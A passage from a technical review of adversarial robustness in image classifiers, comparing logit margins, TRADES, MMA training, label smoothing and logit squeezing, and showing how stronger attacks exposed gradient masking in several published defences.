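Scaling up the logits doesn't overcome this limit, because it multiplies the attack's effect as well as the margin. If the linear estimate holds, an attack at 8/255 on a two-class network with a margin of 10 and a gradient gap of 600 reduces the margin by 18.8, to −8.8, for a loss of about 8.8. Doubling every logit doubles that loss. The classifier from the earlier example, with a margin of 3 and a gap of 60, keeps a margin of 1.1 under the same attack and has a loss of 0.28. Training on perturbed images therefore favours a smaller gap even if the margin is smaller too, whereas training on clean images would favour the larger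 margin.

Seguin and colleagues checked the logit distributions independently, using three training runs for each method. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had 74.0% accuracy on clean images and 41.5% under attack. These networks' logit margins clustered near zero, with few above five, while the ordinary networks' margins were much larger. The size of the logits also depended on when training stopped. Late in adversarial training, the largest logits on the training images grew until their distribution resembled an ordinary network's, although the network stayed robust. On test images, the distribution remained skewed towards small values. This fits the cross-entropy explanation, because a network that has overfitted its perturbed training images makes fewer mistakes on them, so training does less to keep its margins small.

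Seguin and colleagues found that, within an adversarially trained network, images with large margins were the most likely to survive an attack, while those with margins near zero were not robust. In ordinary networks, a large margin did not indicate that an image was robust.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks also have large margins on different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked each class's test images by the network's confidence. Between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

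A further experiment suggests that the margin is only part of what matters in the logits. Seguin and colleagues trained a new network on clean images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained one, and the copy acquired some of its robustness. They then kept the highest logits in the training targets and either shuffled the rest or replaced them with their average. Even slight changes of this kind could weaken the copy's robustness or remove it altogether. A training target that specifies only how confident to be leaves out information about the wrong classes that the copy needs. (Methods that shrink the logits directly have to contend with this.)

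### Similar robustness with different margins

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the main variant of adversarial training. Instead of the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, it minimises the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a penalty for any change in the output under attack:

L(x, y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the vector of class probabilities, β sets the weight of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

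*Bridged Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images attacked with 50-step PGD. The margin was the correct class's probability minus the highest other probability, and smoothness was measured by the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs. The two networks had similar robustness, but the TRADES network had smaller margins and its output changed less under attack. Many of the standard network's margins were close to 1, while few of the TRADES network's were.

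These results are consistent with the small logit margins in adversarially trained networks, because probabilities level off quickly as logit margins grow. With two classes, a logit margin of 3 gives a probability margin of 0.91, and a logit margin of 5 gives 0.99. A network can therefore have much smaller logit margins than an ordinary one and still have many probability margins near 1. Using probability margins also makes the methods harder to compare, because dividing the standard network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would lower its probability margins and generally make its output look steadier, without moving the decision boundary. Some of the difference between the methods could therefore come from the scale of their logits.

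Kim and colleagues identify a mechanism that would make TRADES reduce the margin. A model can easily make the clean and attacked outputs agree by being less confident about the clean image. They prove that, when the attack lowers the correct class's probability and raises the rival's, a training step that reduces the KL penalty also reduces the clean margin. Their measurements during training matched this. From the third epoch to the fortieth, the KL term pushed the margin down while the cross-entropy term pushed it up. Their method, bridged adversarial training, weakens the conflict between the two terms by comparing the outputs at a series of points between the clean and attacked images. They report that it improves robustness, especially at large budgets.

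The "similar robustness" of the two methods is also only approximate. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method, and under AutoAttack at 8/255 the TRADES network kept 42.23% accuracy and the standard one 36.91%. If TRADES generally produces smaller margins, as Kim and colleagues found, then the method with smaller margins was more robust here.

### Dividing the margin by the gradient gap

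A more promising aim is to enlarge the input margin, the distance that an attacker actually has to cover. Elsayed and colleagues put the linear estimate of that distance directly into the training loss. For each rival class j, the penalty is

max{0, γ + (z_j − z_y) / (c + ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖_q)}

where γ is the target distance and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a correctly classified image, the fraction is the negative of the estimated distance to class j, so the penalty falls to zero once the estimate reaches γ. For a misclassified image the fraction is positive, and the penalty covers both the distance back to the boundary and the distance γ beyond it. The full loss takes the sum or the maximum over the rivals and adds a small amount of cross-entropy. Elsayed and colleagues also applied the penalty at hidden layers, with gradients taken with respect to the layer's output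 instead of the image, and this worked better than applying it to the image alone.

Scaling up the logits barely changes this loss, so a network can't use scaling to lower it much, as it can with cross-entropy. However, minimizing the loss requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, Elsayed and colleagues recomputed the denominator on every forward pass but treated it as a constant when updating the weights. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy between this shortcut and the full calculation. With the shortcut, though, each update raises the logit margin, giving more weight to images where the gradient gap is small, and can reduce the gap only indirectly.

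With the shortcut, the method took only 20% to 60% more time than ordinary training on the same hardware. On ImageNet, each step took about 1.6 times as long. The loss included all nine incorrect classes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only the incorrect class with the highest logit for ImageNet.

The large-margin networks did better than ordinary ones under the attacks that Elsayed and colleagues tried. At a budget of 0.1, a large-margin ImageNet network kept 44% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 33% for an ordinary one, and both had clean accuracy of about 78%. On MNIST at the same budget, the best large-margin network kept 90% accuracy against adversarial examples made for an ordinary network, compared with 67% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding gain was about 14 percentage points.

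But the only attacks were FGSM and an iterative version of it, and many of the best figures come from adversarial examples made for a different network. Testing in either way can greatly overstate robustness. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) concluded that methods based on a first-order estimate of the input margin had not achieved strong robustness, because gradients at the image often give a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary.

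### Training at the decision boundary

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, replaces the linear estimate with an attack that searches for the boundary. They define the input margin as

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that max over j ≠ y of z_j(x + δ) ≥ z_y(x + δ)

and call the δ that attains it, written δ*, the shortest successful perturbation. Training minimises

Σ over correct images of max{0, d_max − d(x, y)} + β · Σ over misclassified images of L(x, y)

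so it pushes each correctly classified image away from the boundary until its input margin reaches d_max, and trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way.

The distance d has no simple formula, but Ding and colleagues show how to increase it. Let M(x) be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is zero on the boundary. If a small change to the weights lowers M by s at the boundary point x + δ*, that point is now on the correct side, and the attacker has to go further to bring M back to zero. For the ℓ2 norm, the extra distance is about s/‖∇M(x + δ*)‖₂. This is again a difference in logits divided by a gradient norm, but the gradient is taken at the boundary instead of at the image. So a training step that reduces the loss at x + δ* increases d, if the step is small enough and δ* is the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

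The gradient of M is unstable because the wrong class with the highest logit can change abruptly. Ding and colleagues therefore use a smooth version, log Σ exp(z_j) − z_y, with the sum over the wrong classes. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy, so the weight update can use ordinary cross-entropy at x + δ*.

To find δ*, the method runs PGD with a separate budget for each image. It then locates the boundary along the line from the image through the PGD result by repeatedly halving the search interval. The distance it finds becomes the image's starting budget in the next epoch. For CIFAR-10, this takes ten PGD steps and ten halvings. The halvings need no gradients, so each takes less compute than a PGD step, and MMA uses only slightly more compute than ten-step adversarial training while choosing the budget better.

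Ding and colleagues also prove that the effect of training with the logit-margin loss M depends on how the budget ε compares with an image's current input margin. If the two are equal, a step that lowers the worst-case loss can't reduce the input margin. If ε is smaller, the step raises a lower bound on the input margin. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the input margin itself may shrink. Standard adversarial training uses the same ε for every image, so it could neglect the images closest to the boundary.

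They looked for this effect by tracking 500 CIFAR-10 training images under ℓ2 attacks. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had an input margin below 0.05 in a network trained with a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% in one trained with MMA. Training with the fixed budget also pushed some images' margins beyond 2.5, further than it required.

For ℓ∞ robustness, *MMA Training* reports the following CIFAR-10 accuracies. The paper tested each image with ten PGD attacks on the network itself and 310 attacks made for other networks, and counted the image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

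| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Adversarial, budget 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| Adversarial, budget 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| Adversarial, budget rising to 24/255 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |
| MMA, d_max 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
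| MMA, d_max 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

The results at 24/255 support the theory about budgets that are too large. A network trained with that budget from the start learned almost nothing and scored about 10%, the same as guessing. Training succeeded when the budget grew from zero over the first 50 epochs. MMA is much less sensitive to its setting. Raising the target input margin from 12/255 to 32/255, which is out of reach for most images, lowered clean accuracy by only four points.

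At the standard budget of 8/255, however, MMA gained less than one point over adversarial training with the same budget. Its advantage appeared at larger budgets, such as 16/255, where its accuracy was 18.91% compared with 12.33% for adversarial training. This is because MMA maximizes the average input margin, which increases when an image's boundary moves from 10/255 to 20/255 away, even though accuracy at 8/255 stays the same. TRADES was almost six points more accurate than MMA at 8/255, but the networks also differed in size.

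Stronger attacks weakened MMA's results relative to those of TRADES. A version of MMA trained without the extra cross-entropy on clean images kept 53.70% accuracy at 8/255 under direct PGD attacks, but only 46.31% once adversarial examples made for other networks were included. The loss around its images was so flat that PGD had difficulty reaching the boundary, both in testing and in training. Adding the clean loss made the surface steeper and narrowed the difference to about three points. Ding and colleagues argued against gradient masking because a gradient-free attack on 100 test images found nothing that PGD had missed. But Ngnawé and colleagues list the MMA network with d_max of 32/255 at 41.44% under AutoAttack, almost six points below the original figure. They list TRADES at 53.08%, practically unchanged.

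MMA shows that training can enlarge input margins, including for images that standard adversarial training neglects, but not that maximising the average margin is the best way to resist attacks within a particular perturbation budget.

### When the logit margin reveals fragile images

Because the logit margin takes much less computation than the input margin, Ngnawé and colleagues asked when it can be used instead. They call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins rank images in the same order as its input margins. They prove that if a network is margin-consistent, then for every attack budget some logit-margin threshold separates the images whose predictions an attacker can change from those that are safe. They also prove that if the order differs for even one pair of images, there is an attack budget at which no threshold separates that pair correctly.

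Real networks meet the condition only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, to measure how closely they meet it. τ is the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.75 means that seven pairs in eight have the same order under both margins, and a τ of zero means that half do, which is no better than chance.

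Among 19 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, 17 had a τ between 0.68 and 0.82. All 13 CIFAR-100 networks were between 0.74 and 0.85. The table gives some examples, including the two exceptions. The last column shows the share of safe images that are wrongly flagged when the logit margin threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the images that an attacker can flip at 8/255.

| Network | Kendall's τ | Robust accuracy | False alarms |
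|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 41.44% | 82.56% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 63.89% | 83.42% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 42.23% | 30.93% |
| Standard adversarial training, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 36.91% | 23.23% |
| Highest τ, CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 28.88% | 12.36% |

The exceptions, MMA and the 2023 method of Xu and colleagues, both aim to enlarge the input margin directly. Their correlations may be weak because MMA trains each image at its own boundary, so nothing requires the logits to fall at the same rate for every image. An image far from the boundary could still have a small logit margin if that margin shrinks slowly toward the boundary. Two networks are too few to establish this explanation, but a weak correlation doesn't imply weak robustness, since the network of Xu and colleagues was among the most robust in the study.

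Ngnawé and colleagues largely ruled out unequal spacing of the last layer's weight vectors as an explanation, because correcting for it raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the other exception. They suggest that margin consistency appears when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances in the direction of the boundary, up to a constant factor. In the networks they examined, the distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example correlated with the distance between their representations just before the last layer, and this second distance correlated with the logit margin.

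A bound on how fast the logits can change guarantees only that an image close to the decision boundary has a small logit margin. An image far from the boundary can have a small margin too, so flagging every image with a small margin would catch all the fragile ones but might also flag many safe ones.

Even in the two exceptional networks, much of the missing information was present before the last layer. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the last layer's inputs, using 5,000 images whose margins they had estimated by attack. Its predictions had a τ of 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for the method of Xu and colleagues, and false alarms fell to 51% and 33%, respectively.

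The logit margin can also reduce the number of images that must be attacked to estimate robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen images, picked the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced the result, and then counted the correctly classified images above that threshold in the full set of 10,000. The count gave a good estimate of robust accuracy for the margin-consistent networks and a poor one for the two exceptions. The threshold has to be set separately for each network because logit scales differ. Detecting 95% of fragile images took a threshold of 1.69 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another.

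Research from 2026 still uses margins to look for fragile predictions. *FragileFlow* (2026), which concerns large pre-trained models, proves that a correct prediction survives if no logit changes by as much as half the margin. In the worst case, the correct logit falls and a rival rises by the same amount, so each change closes half of the gap. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) considers a perturbation that has already flipped the label. The original margin can then have been at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the logits. Both results need a limit on how far the logits can move, and the margin alone doesn't provide one.

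*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) derives a robust radius that depends on the margin divided by a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change near the image. It trains for both parts of this ratio, with one term for the margin and another that keeps the output steady when the image changes. The second term, however, uses randomly sampled perturbations and controls the average change in the output. An attacker looks for the worst direction, which random samples in thousands of dimensions are unlikely to find, so a low average gives little assurance about the radius.

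Using the logit margin as an alarm has a similar weakness against an attacker who knows about it. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the alarm would catch nearly all the adversarial examples from their own attack. In the network with a threshold of 11.04, 99% of these examples had logit margins of 0.06 or less. But that attack looks for the smallest successful change, so it stops just past the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. An attacker with some budget left could continue into the wrong class until the margin exceeded the threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues left such inputs to future work.

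## Can label smoothing and logit squeezing replace adversarial training?

Adversarial training produces networks with small logits and small logit margins, but it is slow because every update needs a new attack. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether training could skip the attack and shrink the logits directly. If small logits and small gradients tend to occur together, a logit penalty that takes little compute might also shrink the gradients.

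Shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves ε_L unchanged, so smaller logits are not enough. A logit penalty helps only if it reduces the gradient gap by a larger factor than the margin, but a penalty on the logits at the training images has no term for the gradients.

### Four penalties on the logits

Label smoothing changes the training labels. An ordinary label puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. With K classes and a smoothing parameter α between 0 and 1, the smoothed label is

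y_smooth = (1 − α) · y + α/K

so every wrong class gets α/K and the correct one keeps 1 − α + α/K. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the cross-entropy on such a label in terms of the leads M_j = z_y − z_j over the wrong classes:

log(1 + Σ exp(−M_j)) + (α/K) Σ M_j

The first term, the ordinary loss, keeps falling as the leads grow, but the second rises, so their sum is smallest at a finite lead. If all the leads are equal, the minimum is at log(K/α − K + 1), which for ten classes is 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. The networks that Fu and colleagues trained came close to these leads, with logits between about −0.55 and 4.5 at α = 0.1 and between about −0.08 and 0.7 at α = 0.9.

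Goibert and Dohmatob prove a more general result about label smoothing, which moves probability from the correct class to wrong ones. The smoothed loss equals cross-entropy plus α times a penalty on the correct logit's lead over the wrong classes that receive this probability, whichever they are. One of their variants gives all of it to the highest-scoring wrong class, so the penalty is the logit margin.

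Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits instead. In the form that Shafahi and colleagues use, training minimises

L + β‖z‖_F

where ‖z‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits in a batch of images. Smoothing constrains only the differences between logits, so a network could add 100 to every logit at no cost. Squeezing would penalise that.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, came to squeezing by way of a control experiment. Their main method, adversarial logit pairing, adds a penalty on the difference between an image's logits and those of its adversarial version x̃:

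(λ/m) Σ ‖z(x_i) − z(x̃_i)‖²

where m is the number of images in the batch. To find out how much the pairing itself contributed, they also paired random clean images, usually from different classes. This is clean logit pairing:

(2λ/m) Σ ‖z(x_i) − z(x_{i+m/2})‖²

with the sum running over half the batch. Making a random cat and a random truck produce similar logits sounds like a recipe for a bad classifier, yet it appeared to make networks robust. Kannan and colleagues guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, and tried penalising their size directly. The guess makes mathematical sense, since the average squared distance between two random logit vectors is twice their variance. Clean pairing therefore pulls the logits towards their average, much as squeezing pulls them towards zero. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) goes further and attributes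 a large part of adversarial pairing's benefit to the same pull towards zero.

The original results looked very good. On MNIST, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training, which takes many times more computation. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255, adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9%.

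### Why the penalties need noise

Shafahi and colleagues tested label smoothing and logit squeezing on MNIST, with and without Gaussian noise added to the training images. The table shows some of their results at the usual budget of 0.3. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is on the same scale as the budget.

| Training | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.75 | 0 | 99.37% | 0.00% |
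| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0 | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Noise alone | 0.5 | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.75 | 0.5 | 99.23% | 78.35% |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0.5 | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 98.8% | 93.20% |

Without noise, neither penalty gave any robustness. Smoothing reduced the gradient gap, but the margin also shrank sharply and ε_L fell slightly, which is the failure the ratio predicts.

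Shafahi and colleagues explain the effect of noise by where the penalty applies. Without noise, it constrains the network only at the training images, whereas adversarial images lie just beside them. A short calculation makes this more precise for squeezing. Suppose the logits are linear near an image, and let J be the matrix of their gradients. If n is noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared size of the logits is

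E‖z(x + n)‖² = ‖z(x)‖² + σ²‖J‖_F²

so squeezing the logits of noisy images also penalises the logit gradients. Noise with ordinary labels has a much weaker effect, because the network can simply raise its margins until the noise no longer matters. That is mostly what happened on MNIST, where noise alone widened the margin and barely reduced the gradient gap. Smoothing and squeezing make this escape costly.

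With noise, the two penalties worked somewhat differently. Label smoothing made the gradients both smaller and better aligned. Logit squeezing also made them smaller but had little effect on their alignment, and it increased the logit margin, which is odd for a method meant to shrink logits.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, however, because its effects on a logit mostly cancel out. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 20 or 30 brightness steps, and the attacker could change each value by at most 8. If a logit's gradient g is spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, noise of 20 typically moves the logit by 20‖g‖₂, while an attack of 8 moves it by 8‖g‖₁, or about 443‖g‖₂. The attack moves the logit about 22 times as far, so training on noisy images rarely exposes the network to logit changes as large as an attack can cause.

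### The CIFAR-10 results

Even so, the networks seemed to beat adversarial training. These are the results of Shafahi and colleagues for 20-step PGD at 8/255, with the attacker maximising either the cross-entropy loss or the negative of the logit margin:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
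| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

Networks trained with logit squeezing were more accurate on clean images than adversarially trained ones and took about a quarter of the computation to train. If the figures had held up, researchers would have had little reason to keep using adversarial training.

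The same experiments already showed warning signs. The smoothed network's score fell by 13 points when the attacker switched to a different loss, while the adversarially trained network's hardly changed. Another smoothed network, with α = 0.9, kept 33.89% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 2.04% under FGSM. This is gradient masking, since FGSM's single step found adversarial examples for most of the images that PGD failed to flip.

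Shafahi and colleagues tested for masking in the squeezed network with σ = 30. Restarting PGD from nine random points cut its accuracy only from 52.30% to 49.86%. Adding steps to PGD on the margin cut it more, from 49.73% at 20 steps to 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. The 1,000-step result is below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network later kept under AutoAttack, and Shafahi and colleagues accept that their network is the less robust of the two against strong attacks of this kind. They did not report an attack that combined many steps with many restarts.

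They also showed that PGD with an unlimited perturbation budget reduced accuracy to zero. This rules out only gradient masking so severe that the gradients are useless everywhere. An attack can succeed with a very large budget and still miss most of the adversarial examples within a small one.

They also argued for squeezing on the basis of clean accuracy, training time and resistance to adversarial examples made for other networks. The squeezed CIFAR-10 networks resisted these examples better than the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, though, the resistance seems to come from the noise, since a network trained with noise alone kept 89.44% accuracy under such an attack, compared with 89.47% for the squeezed network with β = 2.

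On CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit squeezing had 26.00% accuracy under 200-step PGD, compared with 16.50% for an adversarially trained network. But the adversarial training used only two PGD steps, so the comparison is weak.

### What stronger attacks found

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own logit-squeezed and logit-paired networks with Gaussian noise. They tuned PGD to each dataset, using larger steps, more steps and many random starting points, and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. The last column below uses 10,000 starting points for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10.

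| Network | PGD, default settings | Larger and more steps | Many restarts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

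On CIFAR-10, squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the default attack but was worse under the strongest one. This happened because PGD could get stuck on the many small peaks visible in plots of the loss around individual images. For some images, an attack succeeded only from a lucky starting point. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them did not solve the problem either. It left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, presumably because it gets stuck on the same peaks.

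Mosbach and colleagues used different settings in their CIFAR-10 experiment than Shafahi and colleagues did. They allowed perturbations of 16/255 instead of 8/255, and at that size even adversarial training kept very little accuracy. They also used a much smaller network, a squeezing coefficient of 0.25 instead of 10, and noise of about 15 brightness steps instead of 20 or 30. Aggressive squeezing may give some real robustness at 8/255 that mild squeezing doesn't give at 16/255.

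The MNIST experiments are much more alike. Both groups trained a network with a squeezing coefficient of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Under ordinary 40-step PGD, the two networks scored 72.44% and 70.6%. It would be surprising if the first withstood the attack that reduced the second to 5.0%, although Shafahi and colleagues also had networks with stronger squeezing, which might have done better.

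Adversarial logit pairing fared no better on ImageNet. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) attacked a network released by Kannan and colleagues, using up to 1,000 steps of PGD where the original evaluation had used at most ten. With perturbations of up to 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class and to 0.1% when any wrong class counted. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. Mosbach and colleagues then attacked a second released network, for a smaller version of ImageNet, and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

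Engstrom and colleagues note that, unlike adversarial training, the pairing objective they examined minimises the loss on clean images and only encourages the logits for attacked images to be similar to those for clean images. Its training attacks also targeted particular wrong classes instead of maximising the loss.

### The order of the papers

Kannan and colleagues posted their paper in March 2018, Engstrom and colleagues followed in July, and Mosbach and colleagues in October. Shafahi and colleagues posted theirs on 25 October 2019, but it probably wasn't a late defence of a method that others had already broken. In personal reading notes titled *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Li (2020) describes the paper as a withdrawn submission to ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference whose deadline fell in September 2018. Li adds that reviewers had suspected gradient masking,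 and considers them unfair. Personal notes are thin evidence, but they are supported by the paper's reference list, which contains nothing later than 2018 and neither of the two attack papers.

So the aggressive settings were probably circulating before Mosbach and colleagues published, and neither group tested the other's CIFAR-10 networks. AutoAttack came out in 2020, but there seems to be no published AutoAttack result for squeezing with β = 10 and noise of 20 or 30. The best available figure is still the 40.94% under a 1,000-step attack from a single start, and the true robust accuracy could be far lower.

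### How the gradients mislead an attacker

Gradient masking can occur when very large logits make the loss gradient round to zero, but smoothed and squeezed networks have small logits, so that is unlikely to be the problem here. A bumpy loss surface can also cause it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a third cause, in which the gradient points the wrong way even if the surface is smooth.

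Their example has a single input x and two classes. The attacker starts at x = 0, where class 1 is correct, and may move up to 2 in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that a small move to the right lowers z₁ by 3 per unit and z₂ by 1 per unit. Class 1's lead then shrinks by 2 per unit, so an attacker following the margin's gradient moves right. But z₁ soon stops falling, and class 1 is still ahead at x = +2. If the attacker had moved left, z₂ would have overtaken z₁ by x = −2. The gradient of z₂ alone pointed left, but the larger gradient of z₁ outweighed it.

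The same thing would make ε_L misleading, because its denominator is the gradient of the margin. Using this ratio assumes that the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest at the image is also the direction in which it reaches zero first.

Label smoothing encourages this kind of imbalance. It gives every wrong class the same target, so the wrong logits vary little around an image and have small gradients. The correct logit's gradient then dominates the attack. Ma and colleagues built an attack to avoid this. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises the highest wrong logit or lowers the correct one, alternating between restarts. It attacks the full margin in the remaining 80 steps.

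They applied the new attack to CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without smoothing of 0.5. An ordinary network with smoothing scored 48.09% under FGSM and 10.86% under PGD, but 0.00% under the new attack. Three published defences that combined smoothing with adversarial training had scored between 61% and 73% under PGD, which would have put some of them at the top of the rankings. They scored between 39% and 45% under the new attack and below 37% under AutoAttack. These networks would have been more robust with adversarial training alone.

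Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with much heavier smoothing. Their CIFAR-10 network used α = 0.9 and no noise, and had 94.74% accuracy on clean images. The table compares it with an adversarially trained network under attacks at 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothing only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| 20-step PGD | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| Each wrong class in turn, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
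| AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from varied starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The last row is the most telling. An attacker who had never seen the smoothed network did far more damage than one who could follow its gradients with PGD. The adversarial examples were there, and the network's own gradients led away from them. (The fourth row is one component of AutoAttack, not the full set, although the column in the original table carries AutoAttack's name.)

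Fu and colleagues doubt that imbalanced gradients are the whole explanation. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the margin in ordinary PGD barely strengthened the attack, whereas changing the starting point almost destroyed the defence. The two accounts are compatible, because gradients can be better balanced at a different starting point. Fu and colleagues still recommend smoothing as a quick, low-level defence that does not reduce clean accuracy. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own transfer test, in which an attacker needed only an ordinary network to get past the defence.

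These results also cast doubt on the claim in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* that smoothing on clean images alone gives more than 40% accuracy under 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Smoothing can cause attacks like 10-step PGD to miss adversarial examples that exist.

### Smoothing and pairing on top of adversarial training

These penalties can also supplement adversarial training instead of replacing it, but Ma and colleagues found no benefit from adding uniform smoothing. It raised an adversarially trained network's score under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but the score under their stronger attack went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the gain under PGD was entirely due to masking.

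Adversarial logit pairing did a little better in the tests by Mosbach and colleagues. When half of the training images were clean and half adversarial, the pairing penalty raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. When all the training images were adversarial, the penalty made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered MNIST accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. With only 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two mean little, and Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that even the larger gains reflected real robustness.

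TRADES still uses the idea behind pairing, but it compares the clean and attacked outputs as probabilities instead of logits. It has held up well under AutoAttack.

More recent work suggests that smoothing helps when it varies between images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that some training images are so hard to classify under attack that a network can only memorise their labels, and that doing so makes it less robust on new images. Leaving out the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 improved robustness slightly. Their preferred method keeps these images but trusts their labels less. For the first 90 epochs it records how often the network misclassifies each clean image, and rescales the result to a difficulty score s between 0 and 1. From then on, the correct class gets a target probability of

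1 − (1 − λ)s

and the wrong classes share the rest. The easiest image keeps its ordinary label, and the hardest has a target of λ.

Lee and colleagues compared this with uniform smoothing of the same average strength. They used two attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255: PGD and Adaptive Auto Attack, which chooses its starting points adaptively and is distinct from AutoAttack. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

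| Dataset and attack | Adversarial training | With uniform smoothing | With difficulty-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.44% | 57.20% | 58.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive Auto Attack | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100, Adaptive Auto Attack | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN, PGD | 52.88% | 66.20% | 76.53% |
| SVHN, Adaptive Auto Attack | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |

Uniform smoothing barely helped on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Difficulty-based smoothing raised robust accuracy by about two points on each, with almost no change in clean accuracy, and it added about one point to TRADES on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the gain was almost 24 points under PGD but only about seven under the stronger attack, so smoothing still makes PGD a less reliable test even when part of the improvement is real.

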